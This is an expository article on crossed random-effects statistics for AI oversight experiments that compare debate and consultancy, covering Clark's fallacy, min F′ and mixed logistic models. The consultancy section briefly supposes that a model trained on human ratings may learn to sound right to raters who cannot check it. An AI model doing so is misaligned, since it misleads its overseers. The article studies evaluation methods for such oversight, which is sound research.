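# Crossed random-effects models for judges and questions in AI oversight experiments

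## What an oversight experiment compares, and why its judgments are not independent

A crossed random-effects model is a regression model for data in which each observation belongs to two groupings at once, such as a person and a test item, and the people and the items are both treated as samples from larger populations. Psychologists use these models when participants all respond to the same words or pictures. AI oversight experiments produce data with the same structure. Judges decide a set of questions with different kinds of help from human or AI experts, and the researchers want to know which kind leads to more correct decisions.

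These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Researchers have proposed several protocols, or procedures for helping a judge decide a question. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier AI laboratory has been documented using such a protocol in production. Evidence about how people perform under these protocols therefore comes from experiments, most of them small.

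### Judges who know less than the experts

An oversight protocol matters most for questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check, but an experiment testing the protocol needs an answer key to score the judges. Researchers therefore choose questions whose answers they can check and recruit judges who cannot check them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the experts could read and the judge could not. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge hardly helps, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% on each of the two answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with language models as the experts. People who saw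 only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time. A protocol tries to close the gap between that figure and the 89% that the dataset's creators had measured among readers with access to the text.

Hiding a story from judges gives the AI system an advantage only in what it has read, but a system might also reason better than its supervisor. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about scientific and technological developments that few lay people know, such as mirror life, instead of hiding a text. They had a strong language model argue before judges without training in the subject.

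### Debate, consultancy and judge accuracy

In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge, who then decides which answer is correct. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 on the idea that a lie is harder to defend than to refute when an equally able opponent is looking for the flaw. The version that Michael and colleagues ran goes as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and states a starting probability for each.
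2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, then each debater replies in turn, with up to 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 may be verified quotations from the story.
4. After any round the judge may stop and give a final probability, or pay a small penalty to continue.

Khan and colleagues fixed debates at three rounds and had the debaters write each round simultaneously. The judge could interject between rounds in some sessions and read a finished transcript in others.

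In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge questions the consultant to work out whether that answer is right. In the usual design, the assigned answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. A model trained this way may learn to sound right to raters who cannot tell whether it is. The even split also makes the comparison with debate fair, since a judge who knows nothing starts from 50% under either protocol. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits to keep the amount of argument equal.

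The choice of baseline affects what a difference between the protocols means. In the usual consultancy, the expert has to defend a falsehood in half of all cases, so any advantage of debate is measured against an adviser who misleads the judge in those cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a consultancy without this requirement, on the grounds that forced false advocacy weakens the baseline for reasons unrelated to the missing critic.

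Judge accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. When judges give probabilities, the answer with the higher probability counts as their choice, so every judgment is either correct or incorrect. The protocol effect is the difference in judge accuracy between two protocols. With human experts, Michael and colleagues measured 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. With language models as the experts and people reading finished transcripts, Khan and colleagues measured 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, and they detected no difference. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore slightly oversimplifies when it summarizes the experiments as showing that judges do worse under consultancy when the consultant is wrong half the time.

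### A running example

In an invented experiment, ten judges each decide the same 80 questions once. Judges 1 to 5 decide questions 1 to 40 under debate and questions 41 to 80 under consultancy, and judges 6 to 10 do the reverse. Every judge works under both protocols, 40 times each, and every question gets five judgments under each protocol. The judges are correct in 340 of the 400 debate judgments (85%) and 300 of the 400 consultancy judgments (75%), so the protocol effect is 10 percentage points.

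Khan and colleagues used a similar design in their main test. They gave 47 questions to 21 judges, varied which questions came under which protocol from judge to judge, and collected 953 of a possible 987 judgments.

Having a person judge the same question under both protocols rarely works, although it would give a direct comparison for each judge on each question. A judge who has sat through a debate has already seen the best quotations on both sides and formed an opinion, so a later consultancy on the same question would measure memory. Khan and colleagues never gave a person the same question twice, or two questions about the same story. Michael and colleagues also allowed each judge only one question per story, and they showed judges the correct answer after every session, which rules out a second attempt. This restriction applies only to people, because a language model acting as judge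 remembers nothing between sessions. With human judges, there is therefore at most one judgment for each pair of judge and question. If judge 4 gets question 17 wrong, the data don't show whether that question particularly misleads her or she had an inattentive moment.

Swapping the halves ensures that neither protocol gets the easier questions, but a judge's earlier sessions can still affect later ones. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) examines experiments in which every participant experiences every condition, and warns that an after-effect of one condition can bias the comparison even when researchers balance the order. A judge might learn from debates to ask for quotations and then keep doing so in consultancies, which would shrink the measured protocol effect. Carro and colleagues avoided this risk by having each of their 507 participants judge a single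 session, so they could not compare the same judge under both protocols.

### Two ways in which the rows are related

The data of the running example fit in a table of 800 rows and four columns. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the same layout for its crossed model, with one response to one item in each row. Six of the rows might look like this, with 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one:

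| Judge | Question | Protocol | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Debate | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Debate | 1 |
| 1 | 41 | Consultancy | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | Consultancy | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | Consultancy | 1 |
| 6 | 41 | Debate | 0 |

Two judgments are independent if, once the protocol is known, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the other. Rows that share a judge are not independent, because a careful judge tends to be right on many questions. Rows that share a question are not independent either. If four judges have got question 41 wrong, the fifth will probably struggle with it too. Frossard and Renaud (2019), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, describe the same two dependencies in reaction times, where a fast participant is fast on many items and an easy item is easy for many participants. In the running example, each row shares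 its judge with 79 others and its question with nine others.

The strength of these links has to be estimated from data. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues seemed to differ a good deal in accuracy. The top two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, though luck could account for part of that. A judge with an 84% chance of being right each time gets 18 in a row right about once in 23 attempts, and the experiment had 19 participants, so at least one such run was fairly likely. Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy by judge and by question and found spread in both, wider in consultancy than in debate. Part of that spread is also luck, and one task of a statistical model is to estimate how much remains after allowing for it.

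How much judges on the same question have in common depends on how the researchers prepare the sessions. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every judge, so two judges on the same question shared only the question, the answers and the story. If all the judges on a question had read the same transcript, a badly argued debate would have made each of their judgments less likely to be correct.

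### Fixed and random, crossed and nested

A regression model treats the protocol as a fixed effect and the judges and questions as random effects. The protocol's effect is a coefficient that the researchers estimate for its own sake, with no claim about protocols outside the experiment. They chose debate and consultancy because they wanted to compare those two, and anyone repeating the study would use them again. A repetition would recruit other judges, though, because the researchers have no interest in any particular judge. The model therefore treats each judge's deviation from the average as a draw from a distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution. The questions get random effects for the same reason.

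Frossard and Renaud point out that participants and items can be treated as random, even if they were not randomly sampled, as long as the researchers could have used others and want their conclusion to cover those too. Recruitment determines which others the conclusion covers. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed best with their fellow judges and wrote the best explanations, so their results apply to new judges who would pass the same screening.

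Two groupings can be crossed or nested. Judges and questions in the running example are crossed, because each judge sees many questions and many judges see each question. Groupings are nested when each member of one belongs to only one member of the other. Carro and colleagues wrote ten subtopics for each of ten general topics, so a subtopic about mirror life belongs only to that topic. Their participants are nested within protocols, because each person judged under only one. A single experiment can contain both arrangements. Michael and colleagues drew several questions from each story, so their questions are nested in stories, while their judges are crossed with stories.

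### What an interval on 800 judgments leaves out

Repeating the running example would give a somewhat different protocol effect each time. The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over many such repetitions, or roughly how far a typical repetition is from the long-run average. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With large samples, it extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

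The textbook calculation for a percentage is the binomial one. It treats the judgments under a protocol as independent tosses of a single coin and gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ based on $n$ judgments as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $n = 400$ for each protocol, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for debate ($p = 0.85$) and 2.2 for consultancy ($p = 0.75$). The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the protocol effect is then 4.5 to 15.5 points, well above zero.

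Both definitions depend on what "repetition" means, and the formula assumes a particular kind. It would be correct if 800 different people each decided a different question. Every row would then have a new judge and a new question, so the scatter among rows would reflect the variation in both. The running example instead reuses the same ten judges and 80 questions.

A reader of an oversight study usually wants to know whether debate would also beat consultancy with other judges and on other questions. The binomial interval does not show either, because it ignores which judge and which question each judgment came from. If the same ten judges decided 800 questions instead of 80, the number of judgments would rise to 8,000 and the binomial interval would shrink to between 8.3 and 11.7 points, but the evidence about judges would still come from only ten people. Recruiting 100 judges for the original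 80 questions would shrink the interval just as much without adding any questions. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark made this point about words in 1973.

In the running example, debate produced 40 more correct judgments than consultancy, but the gain could be spread across judges in very different ways. Each judge might have gained four. Or eight judges might have got 33 out of 40 right under both protocols, while the other two went from 18 right under consultancy to 38 under debate. The percentages and the binomial interval are the same in both cases, but in the second, a new panel of ten might well contain nobody whom debate helps.

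The gain could also come from a few questions. If all five judges were right under debate and wrong under consultancy on just eight questions, those eight would account for the entire gain of 40, and the other 72 could show no difference between the protocols. An interval that distinguishes such cases has to use the judge and question columns of the table, but the binomial formula uses only the other two.

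## The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, for questions and for judges

Psychologists ran into the same problem with words. To test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, researchers might time 30 people reading the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs, then average each person's times for each kind of word. They would then check whether the gap between the averages is larger than differences among the 30 people could explain. In 1964 the psychologist E. B. Coleman pointed out that such a test supports a conclusion about people in general but not about words in general. Herbert Clark used this point to criticize his whole field in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973).

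### Clark's argument

Applied to the nouns and verbs, the argument has five steps:

1. The 40 words are a sample. The researchers could have used others, and they want their conclusion to cover those too.
2. Words of the same kind differ from one another. Some nouns are short and familiar, and others are long and rare.
3. Two samples of words will therefore differ somewhat in average reading time, even if nouns and verbs in general do not.
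4. Averaging over the words leaves two numbers per person. The scatter in those numbers shows how much the result would change if other people read the same 40 words, but not how much it would change with other words.
5. A significant result (one at least as extreme as chance alone would produce in 5% of repetitions) therefore supports the claim that new people would read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It supports no claim about new nouns and verbs.

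The fallacy is to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general from a calculation that treats the words as a fixed effect, as if the words tested were the only ones of interest. Clark only had to show that the statistics failed to support a finding, not that the finding was false. He also reanalysed some published experiments, and a reported advantage in recognizing words with more than one meaning was no longer significant once he treated the words as a sample.

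The argument does not depend on language. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, made the same complaint about experiments on implicit attitudes, in which participants see photographs of particular Black and white people. The researchers could have chosen other photographs, but their analyses seldom allow for that. In a comment on that work, *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Thom Baguley (2012) described the standard analysis in psychology as treating participants as random and stimuli as fixed. An oversight study that averages over its questions and compares its judges likewise treats the judges as random and the questions as fixed.

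### Two equally good protocols with 20 questions each

In the running example, both protocols used every question. In this example, debate gets 20 questions, consultancy gets another 20, and every judge decides all 40. The two protocols are equally good. The researchers drew the questions from a large pool in which judges are right 75% of the time on average, and the standard deviation of accuracy across questions is 20 percentage points.

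The average accuracy on 20 randomly drawn questions then has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points. The difference between two such sets has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 6.3 points, so one protocol will typically come out several points ahead because it got the easier questions. Adding judges does not reduce this variation, because it only makes the estimate of how much easier one set is more precise.

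A test that averages over the questions turns this precision into false findings. The researchers subtract each judge's accuracy under consultancy from the same judge's accuracy under debate, and compare the mean of these differences with the scatter among judges. If neither protocol suits some judges better than others, the approximate chances of a significant result are as follows:

| Judges | Standard error from the scatter among judges | Chance of a significant difference |
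|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 points | 27% |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | 91% |

The false-positive rate should be 5%, since the protocols don't actually differ. Recruiting more judges normally makes an experiment more trustworthy, but here it makes a false conclusion almost certain. Even with 100 judges, a 95% confidence interval that accounted for variation between questions would extend about 13 points to either side of the estimate. Reducing the questions' contribution to the standard error from 6.3 points to 2 would take 200 questions per protocol.

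### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark's remedy combines two tests that psychologists already knew how to run. Both come from analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the scatter within them. The ratio of the two is called F. With two conditions, F is the measured difference divided by its standard error, then squared. A larger F is stronger evidence of a difference.

The by-subject test, F1, starts from one average per person and condition. In an oversight experiment, this is the by-judge test just described. The by-item test, F2, starts from one average per item. The researchers would compute the percentage of judges who got each question right, then compare the 20 percentages for debate with the 20 for consultancy. F1 and F2 use the same measured difference but different standard errors.

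Each standard error leaves something out. When $n$ judges decide $m$ questions under each protocol, with separate questions for the two protocols, the measured difference $D$ varies over repetitions with the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{\tau_J^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_Q^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

Here $\tau_J$ is the standard deviation of the protocol effect across judges, $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of difficulty across questions, and $\sigma_e$ is the residual standard deviation of single judgments. The squared by-judge standard error estimates the $\tau_J$ and $\sigma_e$ terms but omits the $\sigma_Q$ term, while the squared by-question standard error includes the $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_e$ terms but omits the $\tau_J$ term. In the example with 20 questions each, the $\sigma_Q$ term that F1 omits is the square of 6.3 points.

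Clark's statistic, min F′, needs only the two F values:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

With two protocols, this is the same as adding the squares of the two standard errors and dividing $D^2$ by the sum. The result is always smaller than either F1 or F2.

Suppose ten judges score 14 points higher on debate's 20 questions than on consultancy's 20, and the by-judge and by-question standard errors are both 6 points. F1 and F2 are then both $(14/6)^2$, or 5.4. The threshold for significance is 5.1 for F1 and 4.1 for F2, so the difference is significant on both tests. But min F′ is 2.7, below its threshold of 4.2. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{36+36}$, or 8.5 points, and the 95% interval for the protocol effect runs from about −3 to 31 points.

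The threshold for min F′ depends on its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the standard error. They come from the formula

$$\nu = \frac{(F_1+F_2)^2}{F_1^2/\nu_2 + F_2^2/\nu_1}$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the degrees of freedom for the standard errors in F1 and F2. With ten judges and 40 questions these are 9 and 38, and $\nu$ is about 29.

Both squared standard errors include the scatter of single judgments, so adding them counts that scatter twice and makes min F′ somewhat too conservative. A fuller statistic, quasi-F or F′, compensates by adding the same scatter to the numerator. Clark recommended min F′ as a substitute because F′ required a complete table of data and a calculation that the software of the time did not offer, while anyone could compute min F′ from two published numbers.

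Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tested all these statistics by simulation. They generated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, varied how much the items differed and how much the treatment effect differed between subjects, and counted how often each test gave a significant result. In extreme cases, the false-positive rates of F1 and F2 were at least ten times the intended rate. If the intended rate is 5%, that means a false positive in at least half of all experiments, much like the example above with 100 judges. F1 had about the intended rate when the items did not differ, and F2 did when the treatment affected every subject alike, as expected from the variance formula.

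Forster and Dickinson also found that min F′ was usually very close to F′, and that both were too conservative when one of the two sources of variation was small. With neither source present, the false-positive rate was about 2.6% for F′ and 1% for min F′. To recover some of the lost sensitivity, they proposed that researchers accept an effect if min F′ is significant. If it isn't, researchers test for each source of variation, and if they fail to detect one of them, they accept the effect when F1 and F2 are both significant. The tests for variation are the weak point, because failing to detect variation among ten judges is poor evidence that they don't vary.

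Most psycholinguists adopted a simpler rule and called an effect real whenever F1 and F2 were both significant. Forster and Dickinson had already found that this rule does not keep false positives at the intended rate, and the example with the 14-point difference shows how a result can pass both tests too easily. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, reviewed five volumes of the *Journal of Memory and Language*, the successor to the journal that had published Clark's critique. Of 124 relevant articles, 120 reported only F1 and F2, and four also reported min F′. A corrigendum (2006) corrected the paper's degrees of freedom for min F′, which were wrong because of a programming error. *On the use of multilevel modeling as an alternative to items analysis* (2007) cites studies that did not follow even the two-test rule, basing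 their conclusions mainly on a significant F1 and disregarding a nonsignificant F2.

Baayen (2004), in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, objected to the averaging itself. He traced the recommended tests to the statistical theory of the 1940s and 1950s and argued for multilevel models instead. These keep every response as a separate row and estimate the variation among subjects and items in a single analysis. He criticized researchers for averaging correct and incorrect responses as if they were reaction times, when a yes-or-no outcome calls for a logistic model. Averaging also hides missing responses. If a judge doesn't answer the five hardest questions, her average goes up, and a table of averages doesn't show why.

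### When the judges are the fixed effect

Clark's argument applies equally to judges and questions. A test that averages over the judges and treats only the questions as random supports a claim about new questions put to the same judges, but not a claim about new judges.

In the corresponding example, five judges work only under debate and another five only under consultancy, all on the same questions. If accuracy varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard deviation of $8\sqrt{2/5}$, about 5 points, even when the protocols are equally good. Adding questions does not reduce this variation. With thousands of questions, F2 would be significant almost every time, because the researchers would have measured very accurately which group of five is better at judging.

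Psychologists worry mainly about items because they usually have more participants than stimuli and treat participants as random by habit. In AI research, a benchmark can supply thousands of questions but trained human judges are expensive, so having too few judges is the more likely problem. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) treats participants and stimuli alike. It classifies experiments by whether participants and stimuli are crossed or nested, both with each other and with the conditions, and gives the appropriate mixed model for each design. Mixed models are regressions with both fixed and random effects, and the crossed models for judges and questions are one kind.

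Having every judge work under both protocols removes the five-point problem, because a generally good judge raises both averages equally. Debate may still suit some judges better than others, which is the $\tau_J$ term in the variance formula. With ten judges, that term can still be large.

### Can words that nobody drew at random have random effects?

Wike and Church objected in 1976 that psychologists almost never draw words at random from a defined population. Psychologists choose words by hand, often under so many restrictions that few candidates remain. Wike and Church argued that no sampling procedure therefore justifies a random-effects test, and that researchers should establish generality by repeating the experiment. Clark answered that participants are no more randomly drawn than words, yet psychologists readily treat them as random. Oversight researchers cannot draw judges at random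 either, because nobody has a list of all possible judges.

The objection is right that without random sampling, no formula ensures that 95% of intervals will contain the true value for some larger population. But treating the questions as fixed doesn't solve this problem, and it makes the interval narrower. Even when researchers choose questions by hand, the variation among them is evidence of how much the result depends on the choice. If debate's advantage is no larger than the difference chance would produce between two sets of similar questions, researchers have little reason to expect that advantage on questions that are less similar.

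Repeating the experiment is good advice only if the repetition uses new items. In the example with two equally good protocols, a second team that recruited 100 new judges but kept the same 40 questions would probably find the same false difference and report a successful replication. Wolsiefer and colleagues explain, in their work on implicit attitudes, that results from an analysis that ignores stimulus variation extend to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli, and may fail to replicate with a comparable set.

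### What matching and counterbalancing remove

Raaijmakers and colleagues raised a different objection, about experimental design. Clark mainly considered experiments in which each condition has its own items. In many experiments, however, researchers match the items, so that each word in one condition has an equally long and equally common counterpart in the other, or counterbalance them, as in the running example, so that every item appears in each condition for some of the participants. Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that researchers have to consider these details before choosing a test, and that the by-subject test alone is often correct for such designs.

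Much of this is convincing for oversight experiments. In the running example, a hard question lowers both averages by the same amount, so the 6.3-point term disappears from the difference. Matching removes part of that term. Researchers could first have other people answer the questions without help, then give each protocol a set with the same spread of unaided accuracy. If this removed three quarters of the variance in difficulty, the standard deviation would fall to 10 points, and the difference between two sets of 20 questions would vary by 3.2 points instead of 6.3.

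The designs do not remove variation in the protocol effect. Debate may help a great deal on questions that a quotation can settle and not at all on questions about a character's motives, and a new set of questions might contain fewer of the first kind. Raaijmakers (2003), in *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, discusses this case, in which only some of the items in a counterbalanced design show the treatment effect. A regression model can allow for this variation with a random slope for questions.

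Baguley accepted that F1 gives the right ratio in some of these designs, but added that any restriction on the items also restricts the conclusion. If researchers discard every question on which unaided accuracy is far from 50%, the remaining questions will be more alike and the interval will be narrower, but the conclusion will apply only to questions that meet the same criterion.

The simple by-judge test is also trustworthy if each judge gets a fresh random selection of questions, a design Baguley recommends where the supply of items is large. Differences among the questions then become part of the scatter among judges. If ten judges each receive their own 20 questions per protocol, the experiment uses 200 questions per protocol, and the questions' contribution to the standard error falls from 6.3 points to 2. The fresh transcripts in the experiment by Khan and colleagues do the same for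 luck in how well a particular debate went.

### What population the sample can stand for

Researchers who treat judges or questions as random assume that these come from some population, even if they never name it. For words, Lukas Sönning's *Statistical inferences* gives the examples of a language's inanimate nouns, transitive verbs and gradable adjectives. A linguist can say fairly exactly which words belong to each of these populations, but it is much harder to say which people belong to the population of judges, or which questions belong to the population that oversight is meant to cover.

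Tal Yarkoni argued in *The generalizability crisis* that this difficulty affects most of psychology, because researchers draw general conclusions from statistical models that treat only participants as random. He extended Clark's criticism from stimuli to everything else an experiment holds constant, including the task, the instructions and the laboratory. One of his examples is a large replication project on whether describing a face makes it harder to recognize later. Many laboratories took part, but they all showed participants the same video of a robbery, so the project could not measure how much the effect depends on the video.

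An oversight experiment also holds several factors constant. The expert is often a single language model, the number of rounds is set in advance, and the questions come from one dataset. Adding judges and questions doesn't show how the protocol effect would change with another expert. It might change a lot, since Michael and colleagues found an advantage for debate with human experts but none with GPT-4, although with samples of that size the difference could be due to chance. A crossed model of judges and questions gives an interval for the effect of the protocol as the researchers ran it, with that expert and those rules.

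In *There Is No Generalizability Crisis*, Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun-Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç rejected Yarkoni's diagnosis. They argued that nobody can define the universe of all possible ways to test a psychological idea, so it makes no sense to demand a sample from it. Scientists can instead propose a general claim and look for conditions under which it fails. This is a reasonable defence of experiments that test a theory, including some debate research. If the claim is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, an experiment in which judges regularly fall for the lie counts against it, whatever population the judges represent. But a developer deciding whether to rely on debate needs to know how accurate its own judges will be on its own questions. That requires a forecast about populations the developer can at least describe, namely the people it would hire and the questions it would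 give them.

If researchers use a convenience sample of judges, such as students from one university who answered a job advertisement, the random effects for judges describe variation among such students. The model cannot estimate how far those students differ from the specialists a laboratory might hire, because the data include no specialists. Any claim about specialists needs an argument from outside the experiment, for instance that the task tests ordinary careful reading.

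A filtered benchmark raises the same issue, and it is also a finite population. Suppose researchers want to estimate average accuracy under debate on a benchmark of 80 questions and test a random 20. The variance due to the choice of questions is then multiplied by $(80-20)/80$, or 0.75. If the standard deviation between questions is 20 points, the standard error due to that choice falls from 4.5 to 3.9 points. If they test all 80, the factor is zero and the questions are in effect fixed. The choice between fixed and random is therefore a matter of degree, but only for claims about the benchmark, and researchers rarely care about those 80 questions for their own sake. Extending the result to questions that nobody can check would still be a matter of judgment, even with a perfect random sample from a benchmark with an answer key.

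The most doubtful case is an experiment with three language models as judges, partly because three judges give an imprecise estimate of the mean effect. If the protocol effect is 4, 10 and 16 points for the three models, the mean is 10 and its standard error is $6/\sqrt{3}$, about 3.5 points. With only two degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, so it runs from −5 to 25 points. Running each model a hundred times would give better estimates of the three effects, but there would still be only three judges.

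The three models may also not be independent of each other. Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, give several languages from the same family as an example of related data points that researchers wrongly treat as independent. Three judge models from one developer, trained on much the same data, are related in a similar way and may be misled by the same arguments. Researchers who use so few models can treat them as fixed, report the protocol effect for each and limit the conclusion to those models. They can still treat the questions as random, since a benchmark has enough questions to estimate how much they vary.

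## The model with random intercepts for judges and questions

Researchers can keep all 800 rows of the running example and treat both judges and questions as random in a single regression. *Mixed-effects logistic regression*, a textbook chapter, describes such a model as logistic regression combined with random effects. The simplest version has the protocol as its only predictor, plus one random-intercept term for judges and one for questions.

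### Logistic regression on the protocol

Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a correct judgment, the logarithm of the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong. A judge who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. At 85% the log-odds are 1.73, and at 50% they are zero. With the protocol as the only predictor, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i$$

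where $p_i$ is the chance that judgment $i$ is correct, and $D_i$ is 1 under debate and 0 under consultancy. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the log-odds under consultancy, and $\beta_1$ is the protocol effect in log-odds. In the running example $\beta_0$ is 1.10 and $\beta_1$, the difference between the unrounded log-odds, is 0.64.

The model uses log-odds because percentages stop at 0 and 100, although percentages would be easier to read. If debate added 10 points for everyone, a judge who is right in 95% of consultancies would have to be right in 105% of debates. *Mirror symmetry and aging* describes the same problem with intervals, giving the example of a 90% accuracy with a confidence interval from 65% to 115%. Log-odds have no limits, so any sum of effects corresponds to a possible percentage. An increase of 0.64 in log-odds takes a judge from 50% to 65%, but from 95% only to 97%.

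The variance of a single correct-or-incorrect judgment also depends on the percentage correct. It equals $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%, as the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* points out. The variance is 0.25 at 50% and only about 0.05 at 95%. Analysis of variance assumes equal variance in all conditions, so psychologists often applied an arcsine transformation to their percentages first. The psycholinguist Florian Jaeger argued in 2008 for logistic models instead. According to the summary in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/Jaeger*, he showed that the transformed analysis can give spuriously significant results when proportions are near 0 or 1. The 88% that Khan and colleagues measured in debate is fairly close to 100%.

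The 95% confidence interval for $\beta_1$ in this simple model runs from 0.28 to 0.99. It is essentially the binomial interval on another scale, because the model still treats the 800 rows as independent.

### Adding the judges and the questions

Researchers could allow for differences in skill by giving each judge a separate coefficient, which would take nine extra coefficients for ten judges. Baayen explained that a random intercept takes only one extra parameter, the standard deviation of the judges' intercepts. The model adds a term $u_j$ for how far judge $j$ is above or below the average in log-odds, and this term is the same under both protocols.

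With this term alone, a judge who happened to get hard questions would look unskilled. The full model therefore adds a term $w_q$ for how much easier or harder question $q$ is than the average question:

$$\log\frac{p_{jq}}{1-p_{jq}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{jq} + u_j + w_q$$

$$u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_J^2), \qquad w_q \sim N(0, \sigma_Q^2)$$

Here $p_{jq}$ is the chance that judge $j$ decides question $q$ correctly, and $D_{jq}$ indicates which protocol she used. $N(0, \sigma_J^2)$ is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_J$. A positive $w_q$ means an easy question. The variance components $\sigma_J^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ are in squared log-odds, unlike the percentage-point variances in the formula for F1 and F2.

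In the statistical language R, the formula is

```r
correct ~ protocol + (1 | judge) + (1 | question)
```

In *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) introduced psycholinguists to this notation and to the software lme4. They read the tilde as "depends on" and `(1 | question)` as an adjustment to the intercept for each question, where the 1 denotes the intercept. The software adds $\beta_0$ automatically and determines from the table that judges and questions are crossed. For a correct-or-incorrect outcome, researchers pass the formula to `glmer` with `family = binomial`, as the course material *Mixed-effects regression and eye-tracking data* does with subjects and items.

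Suppose the estimates for the running example are $\beta_0 = 1.36$, $\beta_1 = 0.76$, $\sigma_J = 0.5$ and $\sigma_Q = 1$. An average judge on an average question is right 80% of the time in consultancy and 89% in debate. For a judge one standard deviation better than average, on a question one standard deviation harder than average, the log-odds of a correct answer are $1.36 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.86$ in consultancy (70%) and 1.62 in debate (83%). In consultancy on an average question, about two thirds of judges would have accuracies between 70% and 87%.

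The 80% and 89% are higher than the overall accuracies of 75% and 85% because a hard question lowers accuracy more than an equally unusual easy question raises it. For the same reason, $\beta_1$, the protocol effect for a given judge on a given question, is larger than the 0.64 from the simple model.

Baayen and colleagues illustrate the crossed structure with invented reaction times. One subject responds to one word in 466 milliseconds, which they break down into an average of 522.2, minus 26.2 because the subject is fast, minus 28.3 because the word is easy, and minus 2.0 that neither effect explains. The logistic model adds judge and question effects in the same way but has no leftover term. It gives the judge a probability of being right, say 83%, and the remaining randomness is in whether the judge turns out to be right or wrong.

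They also simulated the effect of omitting items from the model. In data with standard deviations of 80 for subjects, 40 for items and 50 for leftover noise, the crossed model recovered all three closely. A model with subjects alone estimated the noise at 62, because it counted much of the variation between items as noise. It also far too often gave a significant result for an item property that had no effect. A logistic model has no noise term to absorb such variation, so omitting the questions shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and the estimate of $\beta_1$ falls from 0.76 towards 0.64.

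*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends reporting the number of clusters (here, judges and questions) and the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that belongs to each grouping. A common convention for logistic models sets the variance of single judgments at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. With a variance of 0.25 for judges and 1 for questions, judges account for $0.25/(0.25 + 1 + 3.29)$, or about 5.5% of the total, and questions for about 22%.

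### Telling skill from difficulty when judges see different questions

A judge with a low score may be unskilled or may have had hard questions. If every judge decides every question, comparing their scores shows which explanation is right. If each judge sees only some questions, the comparison depends on the questions that judges have in common.

Suppose judge A decides questions 1 to 20, judge B decides 11 to 30 and judge C decides 21 to 40. On the ten questions A and B share, A gets nine right and B gets seven. On the ten B and C share, C gets eight right and B gets six. A and C each get two more right than B on the questions they share with B, so they seem about equally good, although they have no questions in common. If A gets nine of questions 1 to 10 right and C gets only five of questions 31 to 40 right, then questions 31 to 40 are probably harder than questions 1 to 10. The model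 makes all such comparisons at once and gives more weight to those based on more judgments.

For this to work, a chain of shared questions has to connect every judge with every other. The chains can be long, and most of the table can be empty. Baayen and colleagues mention a dataset of 1.7 million observations on 55,000 students and 7,900 instructors, in which the average student appears about 31 times. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 117 people each rated nine transcripts of conversations about films from a pool of 200. Two raters picked at random share 0.4 transcripts on average, but each rater shares at least one with nearly 40 others.

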